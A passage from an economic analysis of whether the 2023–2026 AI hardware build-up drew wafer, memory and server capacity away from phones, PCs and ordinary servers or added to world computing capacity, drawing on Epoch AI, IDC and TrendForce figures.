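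SemiAnalysis calls the phone industry a "release valve" for this shortage. It calculates that moving a quarter of phone makers' 3 nm wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. It attributes the freed capacity to weaker phone demand caused by more expensive memory. AI demand raised memory prices, which made phones harder to sell, so phone makers ordered fewer processors and AI customers bought the wafers. TSMC therefore didn't have to refuse phone makers' orders. Processor orders alone don't show that AI demand helped weaken the phone market.

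### High-bandwidth memory and ordinary memory

The working memory of computers and phones is called DRAM. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which several DRAM chips sit in a stack next to the processor. HBM and ordinary DRAM start from the same kind of wafer, so memory makers can shift production from one to the other, but a wafer of HBM holds fewer bits. Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's HBM, says in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that a wafer of HBM holds a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers. By mid-2026 the ratio of DDR5 to HBM bits per wafer was above three and still rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026).

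If a factory moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls from 100 units to 90, and it gains 3.3 units of HBM. Its total output of bits falls by about 7%, although it processes as many wafers as before.

The growth in HBM production is large enough to matter for consumer products. Epoch AI uses HBM sales of about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI gives for an older generation, the increase in sales equals 1.1 to 1.4 billion gigabytes of HBM. The wafers used to make it could have produced about 3.4 to 4.3 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, or roughly 3 gigabytes for every smartphone sold in a year.

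Some of the HBM that the four leading AI chip designers gained came from other AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. The rest of the market shrank by between $2.4 billion and $2.7 billion, about an eighth of the four designers' gain. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and they bought much less afterwards. This shift between AI companies barely affects how much production moved from other products to AI.

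At first, HBM production could expand without reducing the supply of ordinary memory, because memory makers had spare capacity after cutting production during a glut in 2023. By late 2025 that spare capacity was gone. In the quarter to November 2025, Micron's DRAM prices rose by about 20%, while the number of bits it shipped rose only slightly. Its phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter but earned 13% more revenue. Micron's supply to consumer devices therefore fell, though this is one company's result for one quarter. In December, Micron said that it couldn't meet demand in any market segment and warned that the shortage might reduce PC shipments in 2026.

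Prices then rose much further. Micron's revenue in its fiscal third quarter of 2026 was $41.5 billion, 346% more than a year earlier (Ansari and Garg, 2026). In December 2026, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which compiles chip makers' sales, forecast that industry-wide memory sales would rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026. Total chip sales would rise from $796 billion to $1,803 billion, with memory accounting for nearly four fifths of the growth, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs* (2026).

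These sales figures are a poor measure of production. Micron expected the industry to ship only about 20% more bits in 2026. If revenue grew 4.4-fold and bits 1.2-fold, the average price per bit rose about 3.7-fold, so almost all of the growth in memory sales came from higher prices. Part of the price rise reflects a shift toward HBM, which costs more per bit than ordinary memory, but that shift can't explain most of it.

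The supply of ordinary memory probably still grew. Suppose HBM made up 8% of all DRAM bits in 2025, its volume grew by half in 2026, and total output rose from 100 to 120 units. HBM then rose from 8 to 12 units and ordinary memory from 92 to 108, or 17%. But the four additional units of HBM used wafers that could have held 12 units of ordinary memory. Without them, ordinary memory would have grown by 30%, a fairly fast rate, instead of 17%, which was too slow to meet demand.

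AI data centers also compete for ordinary memory. Micron sells a version of the low-power DRAM found in phones for use in servers, and says its newest modules allow more than 50 terabytes in a rack, about as much as in 4,200 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Counting only the wafers that went to HBM therefore understates what AI took from phones and PCs. SEMI reported in July 2026 that memory prices were helping to hold down demand for both.

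New memory factories will relieve the shortage slowly. Micron expected its new Idaho factory to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a second factory there to operate by the end of 2028, and its New York site to add supply from 2030. On a call after its 2026 third-quarter results, Micron said supply was limited by the wafers HBM absorbs, the need for new buildings, and smaller gains from each new manufacturing generation. Until the new buildings open, most additional HBM has to come from existing lines. SEMI counted $48.8 billion in sales of chip-making equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. The reallocated share should fall as this equipment comes into use, unless demand from AI grows as fast as the new capacity.

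### Why a moved wafer can still add computing capacity

Switching a wafer from phone chips to AI chips can raise the world's computing capacity, because a wafer of accelerators can do more arithmetic per second than a wafer of phone chips. The four designers' 383,000 wafers in 2025 produced roughly 12.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 33 per wafer. The per-wafer figure is slightly low because it leaves out chips still in stock at the end of the year. At 16-bit precision, 33 H100-equivalents have a combined peak speed of about 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

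A 3 nm wafer yields perhaps 500 working processors for high-end phones, if each takes up about 110 square millimeters. Each processor performs 2 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 4 trillion at 16 bits, so the wafer supplies 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Using the wafer for AI chips instead multiplies its 16-bit capacity by about 16. At 32 bits, where AI chips are much weaker, the gain is only a factor of 1.2 to 2.2.

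Total computing capacity can therefore grow even when AI chips take production from other products. If 40% of the added AI wafers came from phones, the lost phone processors would offset only about 2% of the added 16-bit capacity, but 18–33% of the added 32-bit capacity.

Memory makes the trade less favorable. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which uses as much wafer capacity as 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Those phones could do about 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second at 32 bits, while the B300 does about 0.8 × 10^14 in its ordinary cores. If making the HBM meant that those 72 phones were never built, world capacity at 32 bits would fall. At 16 bits it would still rise, since the B300 reaches about 2.5 × 10^15 and the phones at most 3 × 10^14.

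Phone makers can respond by putting less memory in each phone. A phone with 8 gigabytes adds as many FLOP/s to the computing inventory as the same phone with 12, so the inventory doesn't reflect the lost memory. Owners may also keep old phones longer, which slows the growth of the stock without shrinking it.

### A range for the reallocated share

Spending is a workable way to weight the components when combining them. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the four designers spent $27.6 billion more on memory, packaging and processor wafers in 2025 than in 2024. Memory accounts for about 70% of that increase, packaging for 16% and processors for 14%. The ranges for processors come from the calculations above, and the ranges for memory are judgments.

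| Component | Weight | Reallocated share, 2023–2025 | Reallocated share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 70% | 10–50% | 60–90% |
| Packaging | 16% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Processors | 14% | 0–20% | 5–45% |
| Weighted total | | 7–38% | 43–69% |

The memory range is low for the earlier years because the industry had idle production lines at the start of that period and ran short only in 2025. The range is high for 2026 because almost no new factories opened, but it is below 100% because manufacturers installed some of that year's equipment only because of AI orders. Micron, for example, raised its 2026 investment mainly to make more HBM.

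About half of the AI computing power sold since 2022 was sold in 2026. Weighting 2026 and the earlier years equally gives a reallocated share of about 25–55% for the whole build-up. The largest uncertainty is how much ordinary memory the industry would have made without AI. Memory makers have often cut investment after a glut. The true share is near the bottom of the range if they would have done so again, and near the top if they would have spent the same money on ordinary DRAM.

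## Spending, servers and workloads: additional computing or replacement of older computing

Chip makers supplied part of the AI build-up by making less of other products, but buyers may still have added accelerators on top of the servers they would have bought anyway. The evidence includes their budgets, their purchases of ordinary servers and the work they run on accelerators. Five American companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) matter most, as Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

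### Capital spending before and after 2022

Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta grew from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, or 32% a year. The table compares what the four companies spent after 2020 with what they would have spent if that growth rate had continued.

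| Year | At the 2015–2020 growth rate (billion dollars) | Actual (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 283 | 224, or 251 with finance leases |
| 2025 | 373 | 416 with finance leases |
| 2026 | 491 | up to 740 (forecast) |

The totals with finance leases come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. A finance lease is like a loan in that the company gets the equipment at once and pays for it over the equipment's useful life. The 2026 forecast comes from the *Financial Times*, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

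Leases added about 12% to spending in 2024. If they added the same percentage in 2025, spending without them was about $370 billion, almost exactly on the old trend. Spending clearly rose above that trend only in 2026. The companies spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of that year, 93% more than a year earlier, according to the Turkish site Hisse.net's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. That is already more than the old trend implies for the whole year.

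If spending would have kept growing 32% a year without AI, this means that until 2025 AI filled budgets that would have been just as large anyway. But growth that fast rarely lasts a decade. If spending had grown 15% a year from 2020, the four would have spent $190 billion in 2025, and about half of their actual spending would have been extra.

The five companies' spending had stopped growing just before the AI boom. A second Voronoi graphic puts it at $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the growth at 70% a year since early 2023. Working backwards at that rate from roughly $141 billion in the last quarter of 2025 gives about $160 billion for 2023, no more than in 2022, so the 70% rate is measured from a year without growth.

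The flat year, 2023, is the best evidence that AI chips replaced other spending within the companies' budgets. The world spent about $39 billion on AI chips that year. If the five companies bought 63% of them, they paid about $25 billion, several times what they had paid the year before, while their total spending stayed level. Their other spending therefore fell by perhaps $15–20 billion, or about a tenth of the total. Some of that cut may not have been in computing, because Amazon's figure includes its warehouses.

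After 2023 the five companies' capital spending grew by far more than their spending on AI chips. If they bought 71% of the AI chips sold in 2025, they spent about $139 billion on them, or 31% of their capital spending. That leaves $309 billion for everything else, up from about $135 billion in 2023. Much of this other spending was also for AI, because accelerators need buildings, power, cooling and networks.

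The share of this spending that went to AI is not public. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and its rivals don't disclose how much of their growth comes from AI, and that some spending only replaces worn-out equipment. Microsoft spent $41 billion in one quarter of 2026, and BTW Media reports that roughly two thirds went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and graphics chips, without separating the two. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Amazon's chief executive said most of the company's planned $220 billion for 2026 would go to AI, but "most" could mean 55% or 95%.

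### Where the money came from

In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $239 billion more on property and equipment than a year earlier, and the money was not mainly diverted from other computing. Their cash from operations rose by $96 billion, which covers 40% of the increase. The rest came from money previously left over for other purposes. Alphabet and Meta, for example, bought back more than $66 billion of their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026.

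By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together were spending $45 billion more than they took in, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, so shareholders and lenders are paying for much of the recent growth.

Using national accounts data, Epoch AI reports that US investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of economic output by the first quarter of 2026. If AI had only replaced other computing in company budgets, that share would have stayed at 0.7%.

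Epoch AI finds that the five companies' cash spending on equipment has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing spending at the same pace after that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or cut other spending, which could include spending on ordinary servers.

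### How much of the stock's growth needed new money

AI chips get cheaper per operation, so the stock would have grown even on a fixed budget. Performance per dollar rose 1.2-fold in 2024 and 2.4-fold over the two years to 2025. If buyers had kept spending $39 billion a year after 2023, they would have added 1.55 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 3.1 million in 2025.

| End of year | Actual stock (million H100-equivalents) | Stock with spending fixed at the 2023 level |
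|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 6.2 |

With a fixed budget, the AI compute stock at the end of 2025 would have been a little under a third of its actual size, and the rest required higher spending. The stock would still have doubled each year at first, because it was new and small.

The fixed-budget estimate of the stock is probably too high, because the gains in performance per dollar depended partly on rising spending. Nvidia could develop Blackwell quickly because it was selling so many earlier chips. With flat sales, chips in 2025 would likely have been worse.

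### Ordinary servers in 2025 and 2026

If accelerators were displacing ordinary servers, sales of ordinary servers should have fallen. The market research firm IDC estimates worldwide server spending each quarter. Cyprus Mail's *Global server market surges as AI spending accelerates* (2026) reports IDC's figures for the first quarter of 2026, and Gibson's *Server revenue hits new record high* (2026) reports those for the second. In the table, the earlier year's figures are calculated from the growth rates, and the figure for ordinary servers is the total minus both accelerated groups. The "other accelerated" group consists mainly of servers with custom AI chips.

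| Revenue (billion dollars) | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Growth | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with graphics processors | 55.2 | 68.9 | 25% | 68.2 | 87.4 | 28% |
| Other accelerated servers | 8.0 | 17.7 | 122% | 8.1 | 27.5 | 238% |
| Ordinary servers | 30.9 | 36.0 | 16% | 33.0 | 51.4 | 56% |
| All servers | 94.1 | 122.6 | 30% | 109.4 | 166.3 | 52% |

Spending on ordinary servers grew in both quarters. Cyprus Mail reports a slight decline in the first quarter, but that seems to be the 2.9% fall in servers with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Many x86 servers contain graphics processors, so x86 servers and ordinary servers aren't the same group.

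Much of the growth in spending came from higher prices. In the second quarter, the average price of an ordinary server rose 33.5%, from about $9,800 to nearly $13,000, while the number sold rose 16.7%. Vendors blamed memory prices and the rationing of components. Shipments were probably weaker in the first quarter, because IDC describes the second as a resumption of growth in shipments. If the average price had already risen more than 16% by then, buyers received fewer ordinary servers than a year earlier. IDC's Juan Seminara said that companies weren't cutting back and were "simply not receiving servers as quickly as they require".

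Shipments of ordinary servers apparently stalled at the start of 2026 and then grew. Some of that growth may be purchases that would otherwise have been made in later quarters, since IDC thinks buyers were stocking up ahead of shortages.

Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026) reported in April that the research firm TrendForce had lowered its forecast for growth in world server shipments in 2026 from nearly 20% to about 13%, but kept its forecast for AI servers at 28%. Demand for ordinary servers had held up, but suppliers were giving priority to parts for AI servers, which earn more. Buyers were waiting nearly a year for processors and circuit boards.

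*General-purpose server shipments surge, boosting Taiwanese connector makers* (Tu, 2026) cites a later DIGITIMES forecast that shipments will grow more than 19% in 2026, to nearly 20 million servers, which implies about 17 million in 2025. On that base, TrendForce's cut of seven percentage points is about 1.2 million servers that buyers wanted and would not get. At 5 trillion 32-bit operations per second each, they would have added 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, around 1% of what the AI chips sold in 2025 added at 32 bits. The shortfall matters to companies that need ordinary servers, but it hardly changes total world computing capacity.

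AI also creates demand for ordinary servers, because preparing requests for a model and handling its output takes a lot of ordinary processing and storage. TrendForce expected Google and Microsoft to increase their purchases most for this reason, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：2026年全球AI伺服器出貨估年增逾28%*, a Taiwanese news report from January 2026. TrendForce also expected the large cloud companies to replace servers they had bought in 2019 to 2021. Those machines would be five to seven years old. The companies may have put off replacing them while they spent on accelerators, or the machines may have reached a normal age for retirement.

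### Accelerators bought in place of servers

Some accelerators take the place of ordinary servers that the buyer would otherwise have bought. Thompson and Spanuth describe an early case. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-center capacity. It designed the TPU instead, so the ordinary servers it would have bought never entered the world's computing stock. Google later claimed that the TPU's performance gain equaled seven years of Moore's law, or roughly 11-fold.

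Even if every AI purchase had been of this kind, the world would have gained computing capacity. The $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025 would have paid for 20 million ordinary servers at $9,800 each, more than the world bought that year. Their combined peak would have been about 10^20 FLOP/s at 32 bits, which is 12–22% of what the AI chips added at 32 bits and less than 1% of what those chips added at 16 bits.

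Reusing gaming cards and former cryptocurrency-mining cards for AI adds nothing to world computing capacity, and Epoch AI's count of AI chip sales excludes them.

### What the accelerators are used for

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a figure for each developer.

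| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 6.1 | |

The total is 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at that date if installation takes one quarter, and 51% of the running stock if it takes two, so it is less than half only with the shorter delay.

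The part of the stock used to train and run large AI models is almost all additional computing, because nobody trained or ran models of this size on ordinary servers before. People now use chatbots for some things they once did with a search engine, but a chatbot uses far more arithmetic than the search did.

The other 10 million or so are harder to classify. Cloud companies use up to 5% of world compute to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI suggests that some may also go to smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely available models, and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Most of these uses are also recent.

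Recommendation and advertising are the main exception. Meta and Google chose posts, videos and ads for users long before they owned millions of accelerators, so at least part of this work must once have run on ordinary processors. Outside estimates from mid-2025 put recommendation at about half of Meta's AI compute. If that share still held at the end of the year and about 1.8 million of Meta's H100-equivalents were running, recommendation used about 0.9 million of them.

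Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running and says that half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half, 2 million, is split between DeepMind and internal uses such as recommendation. DeepMind's 1.58 million includes some compute on the cloud side, so the other internal uses had between 0.4 million and 2 million. Adding Meta gives 1.3–2.9 million, or 8–18% of the running stock. This range excludes recommendation at Amazon and other companies.

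Only a small part of the work on Meta's AI chips can have moved there from ordinary servers. The company's 0.9 million H100-equivalents can read about 3 × 10^18 bytes per second from memory. At 200 billion bytes per second per server, matching that rate would take 15 million ordinary servers, nearly as many as the world buys in a year. Meta can't have run its recommendation systems on anywhere near that many. Epoch AI notes that the models behind Instagram's feed are now large transformers, the type of neural network chatbots use, so the work grew enormously as it moved. The old servers also stay in the world's stock until their owners scrap them.

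These companies know how much of their recommendation computing ran on CPUs in 2019, but outsiders can't see that figure. Even the companies can only guess how many ordinary servers they would have added since then if accelerators hadn't existed.

### Thompson and Spanuth's fragmenting cycle

Specialized chips could also displace universal ones indirectly, by taking away the customers whose purchases fund improvements to universal chips. Thompson and Spanuth called this self-reinforcing process a fragmenting cycle.

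They also worked out when switching to a specialized chip pays. A specialized chip costs more because few buyers share its design cost, so for the same money a buyer could get a series of ever-better universal chips. Let *T* be the number of years that series would last, λ the yearly improvement of universal chips, and *r* = ln(1 + λ). The specialized chip is worth buying if it starts out faster by a factor of at least

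(*e*^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

The specialized chip has to match the average speed of the universal chips over *T* years, measured relative to the first universal chip. With a design cost of $30 million, a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip and a new universal chip every four years, *T* is 2 × (1 + 30,000,000 / (50 × *N*)) for a production run of *N* chips. A run of 167,000 chips gives a *T* of 9.2 years. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, as they did around 2000, the specialized chip has to be about ten times as fast as the first universal chip.

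At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, a tenfold advantage pays off with a production run of only 27,000 chips. That result is less convincing, because *T* is 46 years and nobody keeps a chip that long. The model works better for large production runs.

Sales volumes suggest that companies would have built AI accelerators even if universal chips had kept improving at their old pace of 48% a year. At that pace, and with the $80 million that Thompson and Spanuth give for a leading-edge design, a specialized chip with a tenfold advantage becomes worthwhile at about 445,000 units. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because modern AI chips cost much more to design and make than these 2018 figures.

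The market for universal chips has not shrunk, which would be the cycle's next step. Revenue from x86 servers rose 32.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global server market reaches record $112.4 billion* (2026), and 16.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a small dip in between. TrendForce expects shipments of server processors to grow 31% in 2026 and more than 40% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：估今年Server CPU出貨年增31% 明年突破40%*.

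AI is a large part of the reason, because AI agents call programs, search files and keep track of many steps, and ordinary processors do that work. For now, these processors complement accelerators more than they compete with them. TrendForce expects data centers to move from one processor for every eight accelerators towards one for every two, or even one for one. For 2027, DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施* (2026) forecasts 48.6 million server processors, of which 35.3 million go into ordinary servers and 9.8 million into AI servers.

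Servers without x86 processors brought in less than 10% of server revenue for two decades, but 47.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report from The Register that SoylentNews copied. This increase is weaker evidence of replacement than it looks. Most of the new non-x86 servers pair Nvidia's accelerators with Arm-based processors, which are also general-purpose, and sales of AI servers help pay for the development of those processors.

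Users of ordinary servers have nevertheless ended up in something like the slow lane that Thompson and Spanuth described. Even if a new server is 28% faster than last year's, a generous assumption, a 33.5% price rise leaves the buyer with about 4% less performance per dollar. But the cause is scarcity, whereas Thompson and Spanuth's theory requires a loss of customers. Intel can't meet its orders because its factories are short of capacity. IDC expects supply to improve through 2027 as new factories open. If ordinary servers then return to their earlier pace of improvement, the setback was a side effect of the AI build-up. If they don't, even with plenty of buyers and parts, the case for a lasting slow lane becomes much stronger.
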